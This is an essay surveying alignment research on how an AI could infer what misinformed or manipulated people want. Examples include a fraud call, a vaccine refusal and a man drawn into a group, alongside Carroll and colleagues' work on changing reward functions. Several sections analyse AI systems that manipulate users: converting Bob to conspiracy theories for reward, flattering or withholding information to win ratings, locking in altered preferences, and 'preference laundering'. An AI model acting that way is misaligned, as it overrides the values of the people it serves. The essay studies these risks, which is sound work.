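A request that sets off no alarm may still be distorted. In the table's second column, about 1 in 190 such requests is distorted, which is five times the rate in the first column before any check. Fraudsters can also coach victims to avoid detection. If coaching cuts the detector's catch rate from 90% to 30%, it misses 3,500 of the 5,000 distorted requests, and only 44% of its alarms are correct.

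A bank could replace these invented figures with real ones for the woman's case, because it eventually learns which payments were frauds and can count how many the detector caught. No such record exists for the man's case. To measure a detector's accuracy on requests like his, researchers would first have to sort many of them into distorted and sound, and people who disagree about what manipulation is would sort them differently. Researchers could instead count how many people later regret such gifts, but the man might never regret his either because he really wanted to make it or because he was still in the group.

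## Inferring what a misinformed person wants

An assistant may suspect that a request rests on a false belief but not know what the person would want without that belief. In the bank call this is easy to guess, because nearly everyone wants to keep their savings, but other requests are harder to interpret. Machine learning researchers have developed ways to infer people's wants from their choices, including mistaken ones. They have also shown that an observer can't work out everything a person wants from behaviour alone.

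### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system is given a reward function and learns behavior that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning, a problem Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, reverses this. The system observes what someone does in various situations and looks for the reward function that would explain it (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

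Developers could instead train the system to copy the person, but then it would copy her mistakes. A system that copied the woman on the phone would send money to the next fraudster too. If it had learned that she wants to keep her savings, it could protect them in situations she has never faced.

Many methods assume that people usually choose the best option but sometimes slip at random. A common formula for the chance of choosing an option a is

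P(a) ∝ exp(α · EU(a))

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of option a, and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If α is 0, they choose at random. When α is large, they almost always choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Expected utility depends on a person's beliefs, but the standard method assumes the person knows the facts. Suppose we measure the woman's utility in thousands of pounds and set α to 0.25, an invented figure. If she knew the true risk to each account, she would expect to keep £19,980 by leaving the money where it is and nothing by moving it, and the formula would give her a 0.7% chance of moving it. So if a system assumes she knows the facts, a wish to keep her savings can hardly explain the transfer, and a wish for the account's owner to have the money explains it much better. If she makes several payments to the fraudster, the system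 will become more confident that she wants the fraudster to have the money, because random mistakes wouldn't keep going the same way.

A system can make a similar error about which options someone considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper, fuller one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the researchers' simulations, wrong assumptions about the options usually made no difference to the robot's later performance, but in the worst cases it learned the opposite of the true preference. The bank caller creates the same risk by keeping the woman focused on two options, moving the money or losing it, so that she doesn't think of hanging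 up and ringing her bank.

### Allowing for false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) calculate expected utility from the person's own beliefs. When the formula uses the woman's beliefs, her chance of moving the money rises from 0.7% to 99%, so a wish to keep her savings explains the transfer very well.

But the system can't observe her beliefs either, so it has to infer them along with her wants. The method has three steps:

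1. Describe many possible people. Each has particular beliefs, values each outcome by a certain amount, and makes more or less random choices. Some also give too much weight to immediate rewards, and of these, only some foresee that they will.
2. For each possible person, calculate how they would update their beliefs as they went along, and how likely they would be to make the choices the system observed.
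3. Combine these likelihoods with a starting probability for each possible person, using Bayes' rule: P(person | choices) ∝ P(choices | person) · P(person).

The result is a probability for every combination of beliefs, biases and wants.

In one example, a character takes a long route to a vegetarian café, passing a noodle shop that is closed. If he thought the shop was open, the detour suggests that he likes noodles best and settled for the café when he found the shop shut. If he knew it was closed, the detour is no evidence of how much he likes noodles. He may have been avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because he knew he would give in to temptation. An AI therefore can't estimate how much he likes noodles without also estimating what he believed about the noodle shop.

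Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's. They asked 71 people to explain either this walk or one that ended at the doughnut shop. For both walks, the people and the model agreed on the three leading types of explanation, and both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. Another 120 people favoured temptation. They knew that the character was correctly informed, and they had seen him choose the café before.

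In a further experiment, 50 people saw the character choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model put the probability that he preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of the people thought he did. A model that ignored temptation inferred that he preferred doughnuts. The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so people may really have been evenly split. An invented character also has no real preferences to check against, so the experiments show only that the model's inferences roughly match people's. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard than human judgment.

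### Two reasons to refuse a vaccine

In an invented case, a woman tells her assistant to cancel a vaccination. The assistant would need evidence of her reason to infer what she wants. She may falsely believe that the vaccine causes infertility, in which case she might well want it once she knew the truth. Or she may have her facts right but have a settled dislike of injections and prefer to risk the illness.

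Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and she would refuse with probability 0.9 under either. Her refusal multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.9, which is 1, so each explanation still has a 50% chance. If she refused again for the same reason, the assistant would still learn nothing about which one it was.

Now suppose the assistant finds that she recently searched for the vaccine's effects on fertility. The chance of such a search is 0.8 if she believes the rumour and 0.1 if she just dislikes injections. Finding the search therefore multiplies the odds that she believes the rumour by 8, which raises the probability to 8/9, or about 89%.

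The assistant could also ask her a question, but a question helps only if the two explanations predict different answers:

| Question | If she believes the rumour | If she dislikes injections |
|---|---|---|
| Are you sure you want to cancel? | Yes | Yes |
| Would you take it as a nasal spray? | Probably not | Probably |
| Do you mind blood tests? | Probably not | Probably |
| Would you have it if you knew it didn't affect fertility? | Probably | Probably not |

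As in the bank call, asking her to confirm is useless. Offering the nasal spray is much more informative. If she would turn it down with a probability of 0.9 under the false belief and 0.2 under the dislike, a "no" would multiply the odds of the false belief by 4.5 and raise its probability from 89% to 97%. Asking about fertility would test for the false belief directly, but if she had never heard the rumour, the question would introduce her to it.

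These figures depend on having considered the right explanations. Her doctor might instead have advised her to wait until she finishes fertility treatment. If this explanation starts out as likely as each of the other two and predicts the refusal and the search as well as the rumour does, the probability that she holds the false belief is 47% after the search, not 89%. An open question, such as "What put you off?", could reveal a reason the assistant hadn't thought of.

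### Mistakes about what an action does

People can also be wrong about the effects of their own actions. The woman on the phone thinks that pressing "send" will put her money beyond the thieves' reach. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a system that infers such mistaken beliefs. It first estimates what effects a person expects their actions to have, based on their attempts at tasks with known goals. It then uses those estimates to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

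A system that infers people's mistaken expectations from their behaviour needs to observe them on several tasks with known goals. Otherwise, it could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person thinks every action leads straight to the goal. In a simulated grid world, a standard method that assumed people knew what their actions would do failed to learn what they wanted. It succeeded when it was given the mistaken expectations that such a system had inferred. A method that tried to learn goals and expectations at the same time beat chance but did much worse than the method given the inferred expectations.

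The researchers also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which players use thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The system inferred that their moves would have made more sense in a slower game. It then worked out where each player expected a button press to take the craft, and fired the thrusters that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

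In the bank call, a similar system would infer that the woman expects the transfer to keep her money safe, and find that leaving the money where it is would actually keep it safe. But when the researchers trained their system, they knew where each player was trying to land. An assistant would need past cases in which it knew what the woman wanted while she held the same mistaken beliefs. It is unlikely to have any, since the caller gave her those beliefs a few minutes ago.

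Mistaken expectations also affect the judgments used to train AI systems. Developers often ask people which of two short clips of a system's behaviour they prefer. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next. In their example, someone wants a robot to reach treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the map will reappear on the right, near the treasure, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left. A method that assumes the person knows the map will infer that they value the left edge for its own sake.

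Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip as

score = rewards during the clip + V(where the clip ends)

where V is the further reward the person expects from that point. When the system fits both parts to the person's choices, the mistake about the map goes into V, and the reward function still shows that they want the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy proved that, under certain assumptions, this method recovers what people want even when their expectations are wrong. One assumption is that people imagine the effects of each clip eventually wearing off. The woman expects to lose her savings for good if she does nothing, so the proof may not cover her.

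Confusing what a person wants with what she expects, even slightly, can lead to severe misalignment, as a simple example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows. If an assistant concluded that the woman valued having money in the "safe" account for its own sake, it would have a reason to keep sending money there even after she learned the truth.

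### Why behaviour is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, is betting confidently, and she calls. Calling makes sense if Alice wants to win money and goes by the odds. It also makes sense if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her call could therefore mean that she wants to win or that she wants to lose, depending on what she believes about Bob's hand.

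We could probably tell which version was right by watching Alice play more hands. But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we could do so only because we already assume a great deal about people. They divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which represents how they turn wants into actions. The planner includes all of their false beliefs, biases and limitations. An explanation fits if the planner, given the reward function, produces the person's behaviour, π:

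p(R) = π

They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is short, because one can always choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants. So even an observer who knew what the woman would do in every possible situation could attribute any wants to her by also attributing the right kind of irrationality.

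An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the explanation. By this measure, three absurd explanations of the woman's behaviour do extremely well:

- She wants nothing at all, and simply does what she does.
- She wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing, and always succeeds.
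- She wants, at every moment, to avoid doing what she is doing, and always fails.

All three are little more than descriptions of her behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because any explanation can be used to generate the behaviour. A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, since it must also say which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of someone's shopping would have to include details like that.

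The theorem is proven, but the claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture. Something like wants and plans may produce human behaviour, in which case a sensible explanation might also be the shortest. Physicists also manage to find useful laws, even though we could construct absurd theories of physics in the same way, such as a law that merely lists everything that ever happens.

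These objections are reasonable, but a further problem remains. For any sensible explanation, there is a reversed one of about the same length, in which the woman wants to lose all her money and is so bad at it that she has built up £20,000. When two physical theories differ only by a pair of cancelling minus signs, physicists can ignore the difference, because both theories predict the same events. But an AI system that serves the woman will act on the reward function without her planner, so the minus signs no longer cancel, and under the reversed explanation it would help her lose all her money.

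### Overriding what someone wants

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use the same framework to define manipulation. They start with manipulative advertisements, which lead people to buy a product and might lead a naive system to conclude that those people like it. They then imagine an AI that can either leave a person alone or make them behave as if they had a different goal. An observer could explain everything the person does by saying that their wants have changed and they are pursuing the new ones rationally, or by saying that their wants are the same and the AI has taken control of their behaviour.

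Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish them using regret, the value of the best available course minus the value of the one taken. By their definition, an action overrides someone's reward function if it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by that function.

This gives the right result in the bank call. The transfer has an expected regret of £19,980 when judged by the woman's wish to keep her money, so the caller has overridden what she wants. The worried friend who forwards a false warning would have done so too, since the definition doesn't require intent. The man's case is less clear, because the group has overridden what he wants if we judge by his old ranking, but perhaps not if we judge by his present one. The definition can't determine which ranking represents what he wants, because it takes the reward function as given.

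The definition also has no natural zero point. Regret compares people with perfectly rational versions of themselves, so anyone who could make them perfectly rational and doesn't counts as overriding them. Nor does the definition protect people from being pushed toward their goals against their will. If an AI operated on the woman's brain so that she always protected her savings, her regret would fall, and the definition would count this as an improvement. Armstrong and Mindermann concede in a footnote that their framework doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

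### Assumptions from outside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as behaving reasonably. They think people must already share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much difference such assumptions make. They simulated characters who moved around a grid to reach rewards. Some characters were rational, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways. The learning systems had to infer both the biases and the wants, and they all assumed that a character planned in the same way on every grid. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner could collect by following the wants each system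 inferred:

| What the system was given | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| A fixed assumption that characters are perfectly rational | 67% |
| A fixed assumption that characters are rational but slip at random | 80% |
| The true wants in some tasks, to learn the biases from | 90% |
| A starting assumption of rationality, which it could revise | 86% |
| Neither known wants nor a starting assumption | 3% |

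When the characters were perfectly rational, the system in the last row predicted 72% of their moves on new grids, compared with 64% for the system that started by assuming rationality. But acting on the wants it inferred earned 3% of the possible reward, compared with 89% for the other system. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that a system has correctly inferred what someone wants.

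Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed. The learning systems used neural networks that planned only approximately, and the researchers thought the drawbacks of this outweighed the benefits of learning the biases. The characters also had simple biases that stayed the same from task to task, which is unlikely to be true of people.

The other methods depend on outside assumptions too. Evans and colleagues had to supply starting probabilities and a rule for how beliefs and wants lead to choices. Reddy and colleagues supplied the true goals in the training tasks. For the bank call, an assistant has to assume that people generally want to keep their savings and act fairly sensibly on what they believe. These assumptions are uncontroversial, but they don't come from the woman's behaviour that afternoon.

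Knowing exactly what someone believes may not be enough to infer what they want. According to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a person's feedback and an exact model of their beliefs together reveal what they value if any two accounts of their values that predict the same feedback also agree about how good each outcome is. The vaccine case can fail this condition. An assistant might know for certain that the woman believes the rumour and still not know whether she would accept the injection if she didn't, because she would refuse now either way. To find out, it would have to correct the belief and see what she chose, or ask her about a case where the rumour didn't apply.

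### Language models that infer beliefs and goals

Evans and colleagues worked with small maps because they had to specify every possible belief and want in advance. Language models could make their approach usable in ordinary conversation because they have learned a great deal from text about what people tend to want and believe. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with given beliefs and goals would be to act as they did, and combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. The system then selects the explanation that scores highest. In the vaccine case, an assistant that did this would treat an 89% chance as settled and wouldn't ask about the nasal spray.

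In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents use what they can infer about a user's beliefs. They first examined real conversations between programmers and coding agents. About 47% of the programmers' instructions were incomplete or wrong for their goals, and agents noticed this and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. In an illustrative case, a user sees an error message, assumes that a software package is missing, and asks the agent to reinstall it. Reinstalling doesn't help because the package is already there and the program is running in the wrong environment.

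They then built a test of 390 such cases in software, education, culture and personal preferences. When they only asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to help, its solutions scored an average of 24 out of 100. The average rose to 37 when they told it to first infer the user's beliefs and background and use them in its answer. Telling it to reason step by step, without mentioning beliefs, gave only 26. Adding ten turns of earlier conversation to the instruction about beliefs raised the score to 68.

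This suggests that models often fail to use what they can infer. On the software cases, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 57 for identifying the user's belief when asked directly, but 24 for solving the problem. Its solutions improved when the researchers prompted it to connect the belief to the problem. But language models wrote the test cases and ensured that the earlier conversations contained evidence of the user's belief, and real conversations may contain less. A language model also graded the answers, though its grades agreed well with those of human experts.

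Other studies suggest that models depend heavily on what people put into words. *MindPower* (2025) tested models on scenes in which someone had a false belief or an unstated goal. Open-source models did much better when the scene included written dialogue, sometimes outperforming people, but struggled to infer the person's state of mind from behaviour. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that even when users said outright that they believed something false, the models of the time often treated the belief as an error to correct instead of recognising that the user held it. An assistant needs to correct the error and also recognise the belief, because the belief explains the request.

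*MindHelper* (2026) tests whether a robot can also judge when a false belief matters. In one case, a man named David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should say nothing until he looks for it and can't find it, and then bring it to him from the refrigerator. This avoids needless corrections, and David's failed search is good evidence of what he wants and what he believes. But in the bank call, an assistant that waited for similar evidence would get it only once the woman's account was empty. It has to infer her mistake before she acts on it, mostly from what she tells it, and the caller may be telling her what to type.

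## Choosing between earlier and later preferences when wants have been changed

A year ago the man in the group put his family first, and now he puts the group first. He has no false belief for an assistant to correct. A test of how his new ranking arose might show that it isn't authentically his, but the assistant would still have to decide which ranking to serve. It could serve his current ranking, his earlier one, one he might come to have later, or some mixture of these.

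### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Most alignment methods represent what a person wants with a single, fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model without that assumption. At each step, the AI takes an action that can change the person as well as the world around them. The person's state of mind, θ, determines the reward function R_θ they use to judge the AI's actions. The same action can therefore get different scores under different states of mind.

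In the model, θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as values, because methods that learn reward functions from behaviour rarely separate them. But Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief alone generally shouldn't count as a change of reward function. A designer could handle the bank call by scoring the transfer as the woman would if her beliefs were correct.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal if the AI stops. He scores each action as follows:

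| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| By his original values | +10 | −100 |
| By his altered values | −100 | +100 |

If the AI shows him the theories at all ten steps, the plan scores −1,000 by his original values and +1,000 by his altered ones. If it leaves him alone, the plan scores +100 by his original values and −1,000 by his altered ones. No plan is best by both sets of values, so whoever designs the AI has to choose which values count.

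One natural choice is to count Bob's satisfaction as it occurs, using whatever values he has at each step. The first exposure then scores −100, because he is still his original self, but every later one scores +100. Over n steps the totals are:

- showing him the theories every time: −100 + 100(n − 1)
- leaving him alone: 10n

Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0. Over three steps, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, and over ten the scores are 800 and 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he strongly objects at the start. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have a similar objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

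Someone who cares only about satisfaction could say that converting Bob is right if he gets so much out of it. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up a person's satisfaction over time, and that +100 from converted Bob means as much as +100 from original Bob. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The two Bobs could also exaggerate their scores strategically. If original Bob knew that the AI was planning ten steps ahead, he could prevent the first exposure by scoring it at −900. Converted Bob could respond by doubling his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

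### Influence incentives

The AI in this example has an influence incentive because it can score higher by changing Bob. Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates this incentive if every best way of pursuing the objective makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the AI had done nothing. This definition doesn't require the AI to intend the change, so it covers side effects too.

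The change can look harmless. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with her fast food, though that might have horrified her at the start.

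Making an AI more short-sighted removes only some of these incentives. An AI that plans only a few steps ahead can't carry out a slow campaign to change someone. But clickbait attracts clicks at once and loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system will use it even where a far-sighted one may not. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Longer planning can also create an incentive to change people, as Carroll and colleagues proved for simple cases with two reward functions and no way back to the first. In these cases, an AI that counts satisfaction as it occurs and plans far enough ahead will make the change if the person's long-run average satisfaction would be higher after it than it could be without it.

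### If someone else converts Bob first

An obvious remedy is to have the AI learn Bob's values once, at the start, and keep serving those. It would then have no incentive to give him new values that are easier to satisfy. If it learns his values before anyone has converted him, it won't try to convert him either.

But suppose a website converted him a month before he got the AI. The AI learns that he wants conspiracy theories and keeps showing them to him. If he returned to his original values and wanted it to stop, it would convert him again, because his recovery is a loss by the values it first learned. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his values from time to time may not help, since he will keep reporting the same ones as long as the AI keeps him converted.

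For the man, the outcome would depend on when he set up his assistant. One set up two years ago would hold him to his family, while one set up last month would hold him to the group. If a call from his daughter made him waver, the newer assistant would have a reason to steer him back to the group. The group could exploit this by having each recruit start again with a new assistant.

Lock-in can also happen without a manipulator. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while he still endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

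### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an AI could pursue when a person's values may change. The table shows what an AI pursuing each objective would do in Bob's case.

| Objective | Values that count | What the AI does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His values at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead | Often rewards changing people |
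| Final reward | His values at the end | Converts him, even if it plans only one step ahead | Ignores everything he wanted before |
| Initial reward | His values when the AI first learned them | Leaves original Bob alone; keeps converted Bob converted | Locks in whatever it finds |
| Natural shifts reward | The values he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Can't help him improve on those values, and can still influence people badly |
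| Constrained real-time reward | His values at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | His current values, for the next step only | Leaves original Bob alone; keeps converted Bob converted | Allows influence that pays off at once, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Whatever those values favour | Someone must decide which values are correct |
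| ParetoUD | Every set of values he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often allows only doing nothing |

The usual way of training chatbots resembles the final-reward objective, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer can therefore score well by flattering them or hiding information from them.

Carroll and colleagues propose their own objective, ParetoUD. It lets the AI act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one whose score can't be raised under one reward function without lowering it under another. This guarantees that no version of the person is worse off, on average, for having the AI. But if the versions disagree sharply, as Bob's do, doing nothing may be the only plan that passes.

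Bob's example is simple and its numbers are invented, but one bad case is enough to show that an objective isn't safe everywhere. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either allows unwanted influence or can be too cautious to be useful. Designers must therefore either accept an AI that often does nothing or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable.

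Under three of the objectives, the AI leaves Bob alone whether or not he has already changed, but these objectives work less well for the man. Bob returns to normal if the AI does nothing, but the group would keep influencing the man if his assistant did nothing. Without the assistant, he would have the values the group gave him, so an assistant following the natural-shifts objective would judge the transfer by those values and make it. The constrained objective would probably lead to the same result, and would also forbid the assistant to talk him out of it.

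ParetoUD does better if he could still return to his old values. It would then rule out the transfer, which is worse by his old ranking, and any effort to win him back to his family, which is worse by his new one. The assistant could still do things that are better by both rankings, such as checking whether he would owe tax on the gift. But the model counts only values that the person could come to have. If the group has changed him so thoroughly that nothing could bring his old values back, those values no longer count unless a designer adds them by hand, so the objective would protect him least from the most successful manipulators.

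### Parfit's poet and other changes of heart

Protecting someone's earlier values can require an AI to intervene in the person's life. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI could motivate him to start. Once he becomes a poet, he will hate it, scoring −10 at every step. An AI that serves his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there.

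This isn't obviously wrong, since Derek had accepted that poetry might make him unhappy, but it would be hard to defend after twenty years of misery. An assistant that followed only the man's old ranking might do something similar by steering him back to a marriage he no longer wants and keeping him in it.

A compromise is to give weight to both. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that when a person's values change, rational choice should follow a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. That seems sensible for someone deciding whether to have children or change career. In the man's case, the weights are hard to set. If they depend on how long he holds each set of values, forty years of family life far outweigh one year in the group, but the same calculation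 would count against a novice monk's new values. The man's future values also depend partly on what the assistant does. If it helps him stay, he may hold the group's values for decades, and those decades would then count in favour of having helped him.

Carroll and colleagues give an example to show that no formula based only on the scores can block the group and also permit welcome changes. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so if nudging Diana is right and converting Bob is wrong, no rule based only on the scores can get both cases right.

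Education and recovery from addiction can have the same structure, since people may come to value a skill or sobriety they once resisted. Always protecting people's earlier values would prevent these changes, while always favouring their later values would mean approving of the group.

A designer could give the AI more information, such as how each change in preferences came about. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant. They also suggest letting people say directly how an AI may influence them, though their model can't yet represent this. They are cautiously optimistic, because people usually help each other acceptably without a theory of how to treat someone whose values change.

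### How much people change without a manipulator

People's answers to moral questions also shift when nobody is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two invented patients should get a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case.

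Participants changed their answers more often on difficult cases. They also tended to be somewhat less consistent when they took longer to decide, so careful thought isn't a reliable sign of a settled preference. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the study went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should probably ignore the change, or they may have been working out what mattered most to them, in which case it should follow the change. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show which has happened, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

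An assistant could tell that the man's change isn't noise, because his preferences have moved in one direction for a year, and random changes would go back and forth. But either manipulation or growing up can cause a lasting change. The study is also a limited guide to his case because it lasted only days and its participants had nothing at stake.

### Two proposals for governing change

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will influence what people want, and proposes limits on how they do it. An AI should still try to improve a person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

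- Inner coherence: the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and deeper values shouldn't conflict too much.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, the person should approve of what happened.
- Bounded influence: the AI may shift the person's preferences only so far, and only so fast, compared with a chosen baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the AI shouldn't make the person's factual errors worse.
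- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Epistemic integrity would help the woman on the phone, especially since the proposal also allows an AI to reduce errors where it has good evidence. It would not help the man, who has his facts right. Inner coherence may even work against him. A year ago he probably felt torn between the group and his family, but now his wants, goals and values all agree. An assistant that reminded him of his children would bring the conflict back.

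Whether he endorses the gift on reflection depends on when he looks back. He will approve of it if he is still in the group, but may regret it bitterly if he has left. The proposal measures approval by his preferences at the end of a chosen period, so a manipulator who controls those preferences also controls the result.

Bounded influence restricts the assistant but not the group. If the baseline is no intervention, it already includes the group's influence, and any attempt to undo that counts as influence by the assistant. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that such a baseline isn't enough when a person's existing preferences already encode harm, as in addiction, and that preserving their agency may require intervention. A designer could choose a different baseline, such as the man's life before he met the group, but would have to justify treating that year as an intrusion rather than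 part of his life.

The last condition is more useful. Once the money has gone and his family has read the letter, he can't easily go back, so an assistant trying to keep his options open would have reason to prefer smaller or reversible steps. But the condition applies when the AI is unsure what the person wants, and the man is very clear about what he wants. For the condition to cover his case, the assistant would also have to preserve his options when it is unsure which of his rankings should count.

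The second proposal, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is mainly about the danger of holding people back. In their mathematical model, each person has an assistant that learns their values and also pulls them toward what it has learned. Meanwhile, the values that work best in their surroundings keep changing. If these change at a steady rate, the person always lags behind, and the assistant multiplies the lag by

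1 + α/λ

where α is the strength of its pull and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the person. In most of the simulations both were 0.1 by default, which would double the lag. People also trust an assistant that agrees with them, so they may keep using it while both fall further out of touch. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which the assistant weakens its pull when the person is struggling to adapt and learns their new values faster. This would suit someone who has emigrated or left a strict religion. But their model measures how well people's values fit their surroundings, including their local community, and the man's surroundings are now the group. By that measure, his remaining attachment to his family is slow adaptation, and the assistant should stop holding him to it. Adaptive alignment would also help him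 if he left the group, since the assistant wouldn't hold him to the group's values either. The researchers don't claim that fitting in is always good, and they note that resisting social processes can be morally necessary. Their model shows the harm of clinging to old values, but an assistant can't use it to decide which new ones to follow.

### Corruption by accident and on purpose

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argues that human values may share a weakness with machine-learning systems, which can work well on familiar inputs but fail badly on unfamiliar ones or on inputs designed to fool them. If so, an AI could lead people astray by putting them in unfamiliar situations or by deliberately manipulating them.

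Even an AI that sincerely tries to help could distort what people want by accident. It could give them new powers faster than their moral thinking can keep up, or entertainment they can't resist. An AI that searches for whatever its user likes most may in effect be searching for cases where the user's judgment fails. If someone asks for help with a moral question, it may come up with an extremely persuasive but wrong argument.

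Second, when many people have AI systems, some will deliberately use theirs to change what other people value. Dai thinks the attacker has an advantage because success is easy to measure, by checking whether the target has adopted the new values or begun to act on them. A defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and discussion, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. It could block all outside messages, but its user would then lose the conversations through which people improve their values. For the man, this defence would resemble what the group has already done to him.

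A company could do something similar to its own customers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually moves users toward wanting whatever serves its own objectives, then appears to be giving them what they want. Similarly, when the man makes his request, the assistant receives the group's aim as his own wish.

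One researcher replied to Dai that the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when something is wrong with their intuitions. Dai agreed that this gives some protection, but said that reasoning and intuition often fail in the same direction, and suggested cults as a possible example. The man's case supports Dai, since he can reflect on his marriage at length and still feel no conflict.

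Another researcher accepted that people's values can go wrong but thought their own time was better spent on a separate problem they were already working on, making AI systems try to do what people want. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but it doesn't make the first problem less serious. The same researcher suggested that an AI could defer to an idealised version of its user, or to the user in safe conditions, instead of to the user as they are now. That might avoid some corruption, but Dai doubted that even idealised people would be perfectly safe. In the man's case, someone would also have to decide whether safe conditions include the group.

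A third reply was that a well-aligned AI would share its user's wish not to be corrupted, and would be clever enough to see the danger. Dai answered that some users don't have that wish, so their AI systems might not protect them. An AI could also face choices where it doesn't know what its user would want, and where asking might influence the answer. It may do very little if it is too cautious, but may corrupt the user despite trying hard not to if it isn't cautious enough.

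The hardest objection was that a person's values can't be mistaken by their own standard. If values are what we use to judge everything else, it is unclear what could show them to be wrong. Dai replied that our values may make sense only in a limited range of situations and give almost random answers outside it, and that we needn't treat a random answer as what someone really wants. The critic doubted this, expecting to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than to rank them at random. If an argument then persuaded the critic to prefer one, it would probably have changed their beliefs rather than their values.

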